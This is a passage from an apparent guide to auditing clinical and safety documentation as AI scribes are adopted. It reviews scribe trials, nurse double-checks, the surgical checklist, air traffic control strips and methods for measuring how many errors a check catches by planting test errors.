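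A few users in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* also found that the summaries did not help them remember the consultation. However, TechTarget reports a survey in which clinicians used AI notes to recall visits in more detail than they would have written down themselves. Both experiences could be genuine, since a long note helps a doctor look up what the patient said, while a short one in her own words may remind her what she was worried about.

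In *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025) cite an experiment from outside medicine in which people who wrote essays with a language model had poorer recall. They describe the evidence as preliminary. The effect on doctors could be smaller, because a doctor has also met the patient, whereas essay writers have only their text to remember.

### Learning to reason by writing

A hospital that tests AI scribes only with experienced doctors could find no harm and miss damage to trainees' learning. Chen and colleagues use the term "never-skilling" for what might happen to trainees who hand over the writing before they have learned to do it. Senior trainees in Bowker and colleagues' study said they could not work as they now did if they had not first learned through writing. Knych, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Scribes Join the Team* that notes also help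 teachers, because a student's note shows her supervisor how she is thinking and what she has not understood.

These are predictions, since no study has followed trainees for years with and without scribes. Chen and colleagues recommend that trainees show they can write a sound note on their own before they get a scribe. Doctors at Johns Hopkins also support this policy after a pilot there. The burden is small, and a hospital can relax the rule if the fears prove unfounded.

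Training can also suffer if software replaces human scribes, because future medical students lose a paid way to see doctors at work. Many American hospitals employ scribes to take notes for doctors, and Knych and colleagues cite a medical school where a third of the students had done this job before they enrolled. But saving doctors' time can improve teaching. In one emergency department that gave its senior doctors human scribes, trainees reported more face-to-face teaching.

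### The case for the scribe

A doctor who types during a visit has to look away from the patient. Ten of the 17 doctors in Huang and colleagues' study said a scribe helped them listen, and two said they noticed more of what patients did not put into words. One mentioned noticing when a patient was breathing fast or protecting part of the body. A doctor who misses such a sign because she is looking at a screen can't add it to the note that evening, however carefully she writes.

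Scribes can also lead doctors to reason aloud. Some of the Toronto doctors began to explain their findings and recommendations during the visit so that the software could record them, and thought that patients understood more as a result. Clinicians in the English evaluation did the same. Some considered it good practice, and others found it disrupted the conversation. Speech can replace only some of the writing, because doctors won't say certain things in front of a patient. One Toronto doctor felt a lump in a patient, told her that it needed investigation, and added the more alarming details to the note afterwards.

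The argument for having doctors write their own notes also tends to assume better notes than most doctors write. They paste in text from earlier visits and add material for insurers, regulators and lawyers. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* acknowledges that typing is not the same as reasoning and that less clerical work could leave more attention for diagnosis. Even Bowker and colleagues accept that trainees could do less of the documentation that exists mainly for billing. An auditor should therefore compare using a scribe with how doctors write notes now. If a doctor already pastes last month's history into today's note, a scribe that drafts the history doesn't replace any reasoning she was doing.

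Two randomised trials have measured the relief that scribes bring. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to two months with Microsoft's DAX, its rival Nabla, or no scribe. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises a 24-week trial by Afshar and colleagues, in which 66 practitioners in two states started using a scribe at different times, in random order. The table gives the changes attributable to the scribe, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

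| | UCLA, DAX | UCLA, Nabla | Afshar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the scribe | 33.5% of visits | 29.5% of visits | 38% of notes |
| Time spent on notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −0.36 hours a day (−0.55 to −0.17) |
| Exhaustion score | −0.32 on a scale of 0 to 4 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 on the same scale (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.44 on a five-point scale (−0.62 to −0.25) |

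The time savings are smaller than advertised. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the UCLA result with Microsoft's claim of five minutes saved per visit, and adds that about 15 per cent of the doctors with a scribe never used it. Heavier use may save more time. RheumNow reports a larger, non-randomised comparison in which clinicians who used a scribe for more than half their visits cut their documentation time by three times as much, though only 32 per cent used it that often.

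Doctors in both trials seem to have felt more relief than the minutes saved would explain. Knych and colleagues suggest this is because a doctor without a scribe must either keep switching between the patient and the keyboard or carry the details in her head until later. The participants knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers about exhaustion. Still, the benefit is probably real, and a less exhausted doctor may make fewer mistakes. The trials measured time, well-being and the notes themselves, but not whether doctors made different decisions.

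### Paper strips in air traffic control

Air traffic control is a useful comparison because researchers there did test what happened when people stopped writing. Controllers kept a paper strip for each flight, printed with details such as its call sign, route and altitude. They wrote each new instruction on the strip and arranged the strips in a rack. When aviation authorities planned to move this information to screens, the psychologist David Hopkin warned that controllers might remember and understand less of the traffic if they no longer handled the strips.

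For her 1999 study *Is Paper Safer?*, Wendy Mackay spent several months observing a team of controllers at a centre near Paris. They pushed strips out of line as reminders that two aircraft might come into conflict. Two controllers could work at the same rack and see what each other was doing. Mackay described how the team worked but did not measure anyone's memory with and without paper.

American experiments earlier in the 1990s tested how air traffic controllers worked when their use of flight progress strips was restricted or the strips were removed. In *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control* (1993), Vortac, Edwards and colleagues had controllers handle simulated traffic either as usual or without writing on or moving the strips. The restriction did not make them control traffic worse or remember less overall, and it seemed to help them remember actions they had planned. In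 *Controlling Traffic Without Flight Progress Strips* (1995), Albright, Truitt and colleagues removed the strips. Performance and workload stayed about the same, but the controllers compensated by looking at the radar for longer and calling up flight plans on the computer more often.

Experts can therefore explain convincingly how writing helps people think, and a test may still find little effect because people get the information in another way. The simulations were short and focused on individual controllers, so they could have missed the benefits to teamwork that Mackay saw. Doctors may also find it harder to compensate than controllers did. Controllers could look at the radar again, but a patient has often gone home by the time the doctor reads the draft.

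### Comparing decisions before and after writing

An auditor can start with about 20 recent notes, including some by trainees and some on complicated patients. She goes through each one with its author, within a day or so of the visit if possible, and asks:

- What did you do for this patient that you had not planned when the visit ended?
- Did you ring anyone, go back to the patient or look something up while you were writing?
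- Which sentence was hardest to write, and why?
- Which parts did you paste in or leave as the template had them?

The computer system's log can support the answers, because it records which tests and prescriptions the doctor added or changed between the end of the visit and her signature. Some of these will be decisions she made during the visit and entered later, so the auditor has to ask about each one.

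The flight strips are a warning against relying on people's own accounts of how writing helps them. If the interviews suggest that writing matters, a clinic can compare the two methods directly:

1. At the end of each visit, the doctor records the main problem, her plan and anything she is unsure about, in a few words.
2. A random draw decides whether she then writes the note herself or reviews a scribe's draft.
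3. After signing the note, she records the same three things again.
4. A colleague who does not know which method she used judges whether any change in the plan matters to the patient.

The draw matters because doctors who choose for themselves may use the scribe mainly for simple visits. As an invented example, suppose the clinic tries each method on 300 visits, and doctors change their plan after writing the note in 18 visits and after reviewing the scribe's draft in six. The difference is four in every 100 visits, more than chance would usually produce. In a clinic with 10,000 visits a year, that would be about 400 changes of plan, and the clinic could use the colleague's judgements to estimate roughly how many were worth having.

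The clinic should also check who made the changes and for which patients. If most came from trainees or concerned complicated patients, it could have doctors write the assessment and plan in those cases before seeing the draft, as the Yale students did, and let the scribe draft everything else. If the changes were equally rare with both methods, or none of them mattered, the clinic has no reason of this kind to keep having doctors type their notes.

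This comparison will tend to underestimate the value of writing, because a doctor who has to state her plan at the end of the visit is already composing a little and may notice the missing question then, whichever method follows. The auditor can check for this in the logs of ordinary visits by comparing how often doctors change an order before signing when they write the note themselves with how often they do so when they use a scribe.

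The auditor tests the doctor's memory separately, at the patient's next appointment. The doctor reads the note from the previous visit for 15 seconds, then says what she had planned and what had worried her. The auditor compares her answers with what she recorded at the end of that visit, both for notes she wrote and for notes the scribe drafted.

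## Telling a working check from an empty one

Accident reports can make paperwork look more protective than it is. Investigators concentrate on the missing record or the careless signature and have little reason to study the thousands of forms that nobody would have missed. Many people who fill in forms for a living can name several that, as far as they know, have never caught an error. The fifth step of the audit is to find out whether a check catches errors or only records that someone checked.

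### Safety clutter

In 2018 the safety researcher Andrew Rae and his colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three ways Rae's group thought it builds up: two activities do the same job, a rule spreads to people it was never meant for (such as office staff following precautions written for dangerous fieldwork), or a simple practice turns into a long procedure. Managers have a reason to add a form after an accident, but they seldom have a reason to drop one. Boeing's removal procedure grew past 50 pages in much the same way.

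Raheemy and colleagues held three full-day discussions with 29 construction safety specialists, and one researcher spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. A supervisor described a crew that was warned about heat in three meetings in one day, all for the same task. An electrician said that none of his paperwork helped keep people safe. A welder thought the activities had some use but took too long.

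The researchers concluded that clutter is usually a fault in how people carry out an activity, and that better timing or a shorter form could fix it. They call this "conditional clutter" and reserve "pure clutter" for content that is wrong or obsolete. A near-miss reporting system can be well worth having and still include boxes that nobody reads, so an auditor should judge a form box by box.

The study recorded opinions and did not measure whether any activity prevented injuries. Workers can judge well how much time a form takes, but less well what problems it catches, because the person who fills it in rarely learns what a later reader did with it. Raheemy and colleagues also warn that organisations can weaken their protection by removing too much.

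### When the document replaces the precaution

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, explain why useless forms survive. Safety work is everything an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as briefings, risk assessments and audits. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Prevention is very hard to measure, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is largely a performance, though an organisation may need it to convince outsiders that it is doing enough.

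A form can have a good reason to exist and still catch no problems. If a client insists on a monthly safety report that no one uses, software can write it without reducing safety. The organisation should then stop counting the report as a safeguard.

Some documents may do harm. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) uses the term "enabling device" for a document that allows work to start. Suppose a contractor can't use a crane until the site manager has received a lifting plan. The supervisor copies last month's plan and changes the date, although the ground is softer here than at the last site. The manager files the plan and the crane starts work. Without a plan, somebody might have asked about the ground, but now everyone assumes whoever wrote the plan has thought about it.

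Hutchinson and colleagues offer a theory and don't estimate how often this happens. AI could make it more common, because it can write a convincing plan for any site in seconds. A copied plan may still have the old address, which gives the manager a chance to notice that it was copied. An AI tool would get the address right and might add a sensible paragraph about soft ground, even though nobody has inspected the ground.

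### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, the second nurse reads the order, works out the dose and examines the drug without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what the answer should be, for example by holding up a syringe and asking, "Two and a half millilitres of morphine, all right?" Even an independent double-check is not fully independent, because both nurses read the same order and may both miss a mistake in it.

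Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

- For 3,296 doses (92.5 per cent), the nurses did a primed check.
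- For 231 (6.5 per cent), they did an incomplete check or none.
- For 36 (1 per cent), they did an independent check.

An inspector reading the charts would have found excellent compliance, but the required double-checks made no clear difference to errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21; a ratio below 1 means fewer errors with a double-check). The study could have missed a reduction of up to a third because so few doses went without a full check. It also included far too few independent checks to show whether those work. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

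The nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. Errors in these doses were less likely (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95) and potentially less serious. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd is asking her colleague a real question, which may explain the difference. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so the nurses who asked may simply have been more careful.

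Earlier research is no more conclusive. Koyama and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking, rated three of them as good, and found none that measured harm to patients. Three were randomised trials:

- On three Australian wards for older patients, nurses made 2.1 recorded errors per 1,000 doses when two of them checked and 3.0 when one did. The researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, and errors fell on every ward as the study went on.
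- In an American trial of insulin injections, double-checking seemed to reduce errors, but the difference could have been chance once the analysis allowed for the same nurse giving many doses. Nurses reported their own errors in the double-check group, while researchers looked for errors in the charts of the other group, which made double-checking look better than it was.
- In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33 per cent of those told to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 per cent of those checking alone. For a wrong drug the figures were 100 and 54 per cent. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy.

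The results lean towards double-checking, but each trial has a flaw that could account for its result. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity, responded to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, advising hospitals to keep using independent checks judiciously. That seems right, because the studies mostly tested something weaker than independent checks. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

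Nurses may also leave out the most useful part of a check. In one British children's hospital covered by the review, they completed 11 of the procedure's 15 steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but checked the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation involving opioid drugs, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

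Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a second nurse, or a belief that the risk was low. A hospital that wants software to replace the second nurse should compare the software with the check nurses actually do. It should also ask whether an independent check for a few dangerous drugs would be a better use of the same hours.

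### The surgical checklist dispute

There is a similar argument about the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which has 19 items. The surgical team confirms them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested it in eight hospitals around the world and found that deaths fell by almost half. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had told hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. They found no significant change in deaths or in complications overall.

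| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Day surgery | About 10% | About 61% |
| How hospitals adopted the checklist | Local leader, training and visits from the researchers | Varied; no required team training |

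Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after, without a control group. The Ontario study was large enough to detect a fall in the death rate like the one Haynes and colleagues found. Its confidence interval for the odds ratio for death (0.80 to 1.03) doesn't allow for a halving, but it does allow for a reduction of up to a fifth, which would still be worth having.

The mix of patients may explain part of the difference. Ontario's figures included many eye operations and other day surgery, in which few people die whatever the team does. The mix can't explain all of it, because Urbach and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths among emergency patients or those who stayed in hospital.

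The eight hospitals also changed their procedures when they adopted the checklist. Three had to start giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Better timing of antibiotics is a believable way for a checklist to save lives, but a hospital that already gives them on time would not benefit in this way.

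Another hospital's results are harder to explain. Staff there took all six measured safety steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet the complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The new team briefings may have helped, or people may have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but the teams knew about the study either way.

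Staff in Ontario may also have ticked the boxes without doing the steps. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 per cent of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote an editorial on the study, which The Hospitalist covered under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Nobody filmed the Ontario operations, but *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the electronic records. The records showed 89 per cent of checklist items as completed, while the video showed 47 per cent. Staff started the checklist before every anaesthetic and every first cut, so a hospital that counts only whether they used it could truthfully report 100 per cent for those two stages.

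Other operating rooms show the same gap. In *Mining the Gap*, Turley and Brindle (2026) discuss a Belgian surgical team that followed the checklist less closely than it reported, perhaps because using it had become a habit. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death there were much lower after full completion and no lower after partial completion. But a team rushing to save a dying patient is also more likely to leave the checklist unfinished, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of completing the missing items.

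The two studies are compatible if the checklist helps teams that talk through it and does little for teams told to report that they have used it. Nobody has proved this explanation, but it fits the video evidence. A hospital deciding whether software should fill in its checklist needs to know whether its teams talk through the items. If they do, the software should record the conversation without replacing it.

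### Signing without looking

American mechanics call it pencil-whipping when someone signs for work or an inspection that never happened. The painted-over rivets beside Boeing's door plug may be an example, although an honest mistake would leave the same false signature.

More often the signer has checked something, but too little. The Boeing inspector checked only the earlier signatures, and the Continental Express inspector took a quick walk around the tail. These shortcuts are understandable when the part is hard to reach, a trusted colleague did the work, and the last few hundred inspections found nothing. Mechanics who normally do every step properly may also sign the whole card at the end of the shift. If they missed a step that day, they may remember doing it because they always do.

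To find out whether a check works, an auditor needs to inspect the work itself as well as the paperwork. Boeing's staff discovered the paint by looking at the rivets. An auditor can do the same by having a second inspector, who should not know who signed, re-examine a random sample of signed jobs before anyone closes the panels. Including night and weekend jobs in the sample will also show whether the check weakens when fewer people are around.

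### Why a second checker can make the first one careless

Organisations often respond to an accident by adding a signature, and Scott Sagan's work on extra safeguards explains how this can backfire. Writing about guards at nuclear sites, he argued that people who know others are also on watch may leave the work to them, which he called social shirking. An organisation that feels well protected may also take bigger risks.

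Qualitative studies cited by Koyama and colleagues suggest that responsibility can spread between the two checkers and that a junior nurse may not correct a senior colleague's error. In the simulation with 43 pairs, researchers saw junior nurses hold back in this way. None of this shows how much less careful the checking becomes when a second checker is added.

Some invented figures show how much less careful nurses would have to become to cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose a nurse working alone catches 90 of every 100 errors, but when two nurses check, each relaxes and catches only 75. If their misses are unrelated, the second nurse catches 75 per cent of the 25 errors the first misses, and about six get through. That is still fewer than the ten that get past a nurse working alone. The pair does worse only if each nurse catches fewer than about 68, because at that rate 32 per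 cent of 32 errors get through, which is just over ten.

A second check may make the first nurse slightly less careful. That small loss of care does not make a truly independent check harmful, but it may make a primed check harmful, because a second nurse who has seen the first nurse's answer tends to miss the same errors. If she only ever repeats that answer, she catches no errors, and any care the first nurse gives up because of her makes errors more likely. The same could happen when a mechanic knows that software will check his entry afterwards.

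### What malpractice claims can show

People who defend documentation often point to lawsuits. CRICO insures Harvard's teaching hospitals against malpractice claims. It promotes a 2024 report by its data division, Candello, by citing the finding that 20 per cent of cases involve at least one documentation failure. Such a failure turns a likely win for the defendant into an unlikely one.

This is good evidence that poor notes lose lawsuits, but not that good notes prevent injuries. To test that, we would need to know how often notes are poor when nothing goes wrong. If a fifth of all patients' notes have a comparable gap, the figure for lawsuits is what we would expect by chance.

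Poor notes could be more common in cases of severe harm without having caused the harm. Emergencies produce both hurried notes and bad outcomes. Lawyers and experts also search a record harder when a patient has died, so they find more faults in it. And a missing entry may matter only in court, where a doctor who examined the patient properly can't prove it without the entry.

Some documentation failures injure patients, for instance when nobody records an allergy and the next doctor prescribes the drug. An auditor with access to malpractice claims could read each one and separate those in which a later clinician acted on the faulty record from those in which the fault was discovered only during the lawsuit. Only the first group shows that patients' safety depended on the record. This distinction matters for AI scribes because fuller notes could help a hospital win more lawsuits even while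 its doctors notice fewer problems.

### Signs of an empty check

An auditor can use records to decide where to look. Each pattern in this table is a reason to investigate but also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signer never rejects anything | She may approve whatever arrives | The work is good, or people fix errors by phone before she signs | Ask for drafts and messages; examine a sample of approved work |
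| Checks take an impossibly short time | Nobody could have read the document | The signer did the check earlier and entered it later | Watch the check; compare the log with other records of where she was |
| Entries are identical | Someone may be copying them | The correct answer really is the same each time | Compare them with an instrument or another record |
| Compliance is always close to 100% | Staff may record the form and not the steps | Staff do the step every time, or the software won't let them continue without it | Observe individual items |

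A lack of rejections can be weak evidence that a check is empty. Suppose a supervisor has signed 400 forms without sending one back. If one form in 100 contains an error and she catches half of them, she would reject two in 400 on average, but about one time in seven she would reject none by luck alone. After 2,000 forms without a rejection, luck is no longer a reasonable explanation, and either errors are much rarer than the auditor assumed or the supervisor is not finding them. The auditor also needs to look outside the form, as the ward clerk's phone call shows, because the order that reached the pharmacy was already correct.

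Times in the log need similar care. A nurse may check eight patients' drugs at the bedside and enter all eight checks within a minute when she gets back to a computer. Entries that close together look faked, although she did the checks. But if the log shows her approving a dose on one ward while her badge opened a door on another, late entry can explain it only if the log records when she typed the entry rather than when she did the check.

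Identical entries are easiest to judge when something else has measured the same thing. In another invented case, a clinic's staff write down the temperature of the vaccine refrigerator twice a day, and the sheet shows 4 degrees every time for three months. If the refrigerator's recorder shows temperatures between 3.6 and 4.4 degrees throughout, the staff were probably rounding. If it shows that the temperature reached 9 degrees on two afternoons, the staff either weren't reading the thermometer or read it only after the refrigerator had cooled down again. The clinic should keep the recorder, add an alarm to it, and stop using the sheet.

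AI can remove the signs of an empty check, such as repeated wording, blank boxes and times bunched together, so the auditor has to look for them before the organisation automates the step. A tool that drafts inspection notes will vary the wording, fill every box and, if it works through a queue, space out the times. Its notes will look more like records of careful inspection than the old ones did, even if nobody inspects anything.

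If the evidence doesn't settle whether a check is empty, the organisation can plant known errors and count how many the check finds. The danger may be real even if the check is empty. If nurses rarely recalculate doses before adding the second signature, removing that signature takes away little or no protection, but children can still receive the wrong dose. The hospital may need to build the check its policy already describes.

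## Measuring how many errors a step catches

The map of the ward showed that the clerk made six catches in four weeks, but it could not show how many wrong doses she missed. The sixth step of the audit is to estimate the catch rate. An auditor can use a log of catches, plant errors and count how many of them are caught, or compare what two reviewers find when they work separately.

### Deciding what counts as an error

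*Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (2018) found 36 studies with error rates from 0.2 to 90.6 per cent. Different definitions of an error explain only part of that range, because the studies also covered different settings and different stages of giving a drug. But even on a single ward, the definition can greatly change the measured catch rate. Suppose a reviewer receives 50 orders with a missing date and 20 with a wrong dose, and catches 45 of the missing dates and five of the wrong doses. Her catch rate is 71 per cent if both kinds count as errors and 25 per cent if only wrong doses count.

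Colleagues often disagree about what to count. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 staff at a hospital in Ontario. One nurse educator said there was no agreement on what a near miss was. The nurses did not count it as a near miss if a doctor wrote an order in the wrong patient's chart and a nurse had him move it. The count can also depend on the instructions reviewers receive, as it did in an audit of AI scribes' notes described later.

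The auditor should therefore write the definition down before anyone starts counting. It needs to settle:

- which documents, and which parts of them, it covers
- what makes an entry wrong, such as a conflict with the hospital's dose table or with what the prescriber says she meant
- whether omissions and late entries count
- how to grade severity, so that missing dates don't hide wrong doses
- what the checker has to do for a catch to count

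People can notice an error and still let it through. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes a trial in which radiation therapists reviewed CT scans containing planted errors. One therapist pointed out every error aloud, was then distracted, and approved all the scans. An error should therefore count as caught only if someone stopped or corrected the document.

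Two people can then test the definition by separately classifying the same 30 or so old documents. Where they disagree, the wording needs to be clearer. The definition should stay fixed once the measurement begins, because changing it halfway through can look like a change in the catch rate.

### Keeping a catch log

For four to eight weeks, everyone who handles the document notes each correction they make or ask for. They record what was wrong, where the error arose, how they noticed it, and what would probably have happened if they hadn't. Each entry should take less than a minute to write, and somebody else can grade the error's severity later.

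*Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a log of this kind at a hospital in New South Wales. Pharmacists recorded the type and potential severity of each prescribing error they stopped, with a short account of it, and specialists received reports for their own areas. Of the 21 senior clinicians surveyed about these reports, ten replied, and all ten found them valuable. A log is a good way to learn what kinds of error a step catches.

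Near-miss reports are a poor way to count the errors a step catches, because people leave things out. Most of the staff Hewitt and Chreim interviewed fixed a problem and forgot about it. One nurse described picking up the wrong bag of fluid, noticing, and putting it back. She had been told to report such things, but said "we would drown in paperwork if we did that". *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies* quotes staff who forgot to record near misses when the shop was full, or who feared that a long list would get their pharmacy blacklisted.

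Incident reports can miss almost all errors. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney hospitals and found 12,567 prescribing errors, of which about one in 800 had an incident report. Staff had detected 118 of the 539 errors likely to harm a patient, and reported seven. The hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* describes an American psychiatric hospital where reviewers found 2,194 errors and staff had reported nine for the same patients. A short log that staff have agreed to keep should capture more than these permanent reporting systems did. But if entries rise in the third week, an auditor can't tell whether there were more errors or staff had got used to recording them.

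Even a complete log of catches would leave out the errors the step missed, so one remedy is to check a sample of documents after they have left it. Suppose the clerk logs six wrong doses caught in 1,000 orders. A pharmacist then checks a random 250 of the other 994, exactly as the clerk passed them on, and finds five wrong doses. That suggests about 20 among the 994, so roughly 26 wrong doses reached the clerk and she caught 23 per cent of them. Because the estimate rests on only five errors, the true figure could easily lie between 12 and 48 per cent. The estimate will be too low if she forgot to log some catches and too high if the pharmacist overlooked some errors. A similar audit by Westbrook and colleagues put the staff's catch rate for potentially harmful errors at 22 per cent.

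### Planting errors

A seeded error is an error that an auditor plants in a controlled test. Because the auditor knows how many errors they planted, they can calculate the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers find 30 of 50, the catch rate is 60 per cent.

Chance affects that figure, so the auditor should report it with a 95 per cent interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result.

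| Errors planted | Errors found | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 200 | 120 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted errors. Even if reviewers find all 100 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because someone who misses 3 per cent would find 100 in a row about one time in 20. When reviewers miss none, this upper limit is three divided by the number planted, so finding all 300 of 300 errors lowers it to 1 per cent. These calculations treat each planted error as an independent test. Fifty copies of the same mistake, or 50 errors given to one reviewer on one afternoon, provide much less evidence than the table suggests.

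The best-known example in medicine comes from breast screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped the mammograms of 50 women with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of them cancers, in a laboratory session of about three hours, and missed 12 per cent on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

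The readers knew that the laboratory cases were a test, so the number of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings. But in laboratory experiments on visual search, people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so rarity is probably a large part of the explanation. An auditor who gives a reviewer 20 forms, ten of them with errors, will therefore overestimate the share of errors the reviewer catches in normal work. The screening study added its cases so slowly that cancers rose only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent of the workload, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case.

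Airports routinely plant errors to test their baggage screening. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and records whether the security officer spots it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require it. At many airports under EU rules, officers who score below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. The planted images also give officers practice and feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

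At one European airport, officers found 88 per cent of the projected threats. But when 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images, about a third looked wrong, either because the object seemed to pass through another item or because no terrorist would have put it there. This was true of 65 per cent of the images where the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those where it had added the threat to a bag. Officers may find some threats because they look fake, so the 88 per cent figure could overstate how well officers would find real ones.

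### Choosing realistic errors and counting false alarms

The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed planting defects in programs in 1972. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports that later critics raised the same objection, that planted defects were much easier to find than natural ones.

Real errors from the organisation's own past make better seeds than invented ones. The catch log contains only errors that somebody caught, so a fair test also needs errors that got through, taken from incident reports, complaints and audits. The screening study, for example, included some cancers from mammograms that a radiologist had originally passed as normal.

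A careful reader should also be able to detect the error from the document in front of her. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers of scientific papers, changed a figure such as "2.25×" to "2.5×" in one place and left the correct figure elsewhere. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a dose that doesn't match the patient's weight on the same page.

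The set needs to include omissions because reviewers tend to check what is there. In the radiotherapy trial with the distracted therapist, physicists reviewed the outlines that software had drawn around patients' organs. The only error in their final set of cases was some missing CT slices, and none of the physicists noticed. For a ward, the auditor might leave out an allergy, a stop date or a drug the patient takes at home.

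The test must include correct documents too, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, asked five physicists to review 20 radiotherapy plans made by AI. Five plans contained wrong settings, and in four of those the errors included the margin, the extra tissue treated around the target to allow for movement. Two physicists never commented on margins in the main test and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four, but they accepted only two, five and ten of the 16 plans with correct margins. Busy colleagues would soon learn to ignore the physicist who accepted only two, because so many of the objections would be false alarms.

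The results for prescriptions were clearer. Four of the five physicists caught the wrong prescription in the first ten plans, three caught the one in the second ten, and nobody questioned a correct one. The study had too few planted errors to give a precise catch rate, but it found that two of the five physicists did not check margins at all, which an average would have hidden.

### Keeping planted errors away from patients

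A planted overdose is dangerous if anyone acts on it. The screening study gave its cases fictitious names and numbers, kept them out of official reports, and told a radiologist that a case was a test only when she tried to file an abnormal result. All 14 had agreed in writing to take part. A hospital that tests its order checks could adopt these rules:

1. Plant errors only in test copies for invented patients, never in a real order.
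2. Have one person keep a numbered list of every planted error and its location.
3. Block the copies at the next step, so that the pharmacy cannot dispense from them.
4. Remove every copy at the end and tick it off the list. If one is missing, look for it before doing anything else.
5. Tell staff that the test will run at some time in the next few months, and ask for their consent.

Staff should also know beforehand who will see their individual results. Airports use such results to send people for retraining, but a hospital that wants to know whether a step works can report just the total. This matters because people who fear punishment will look for the test cases instead of the errors.

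In aircraft maintenance, the auditor can plant errors in a training rig, a scrapped part or a copy of the paperwork, but should not loosen a bolt on an aircraft that is going to fly. The drawback of these substitutes is that mechanics will know they are being tested.

### Comparing two reviewers

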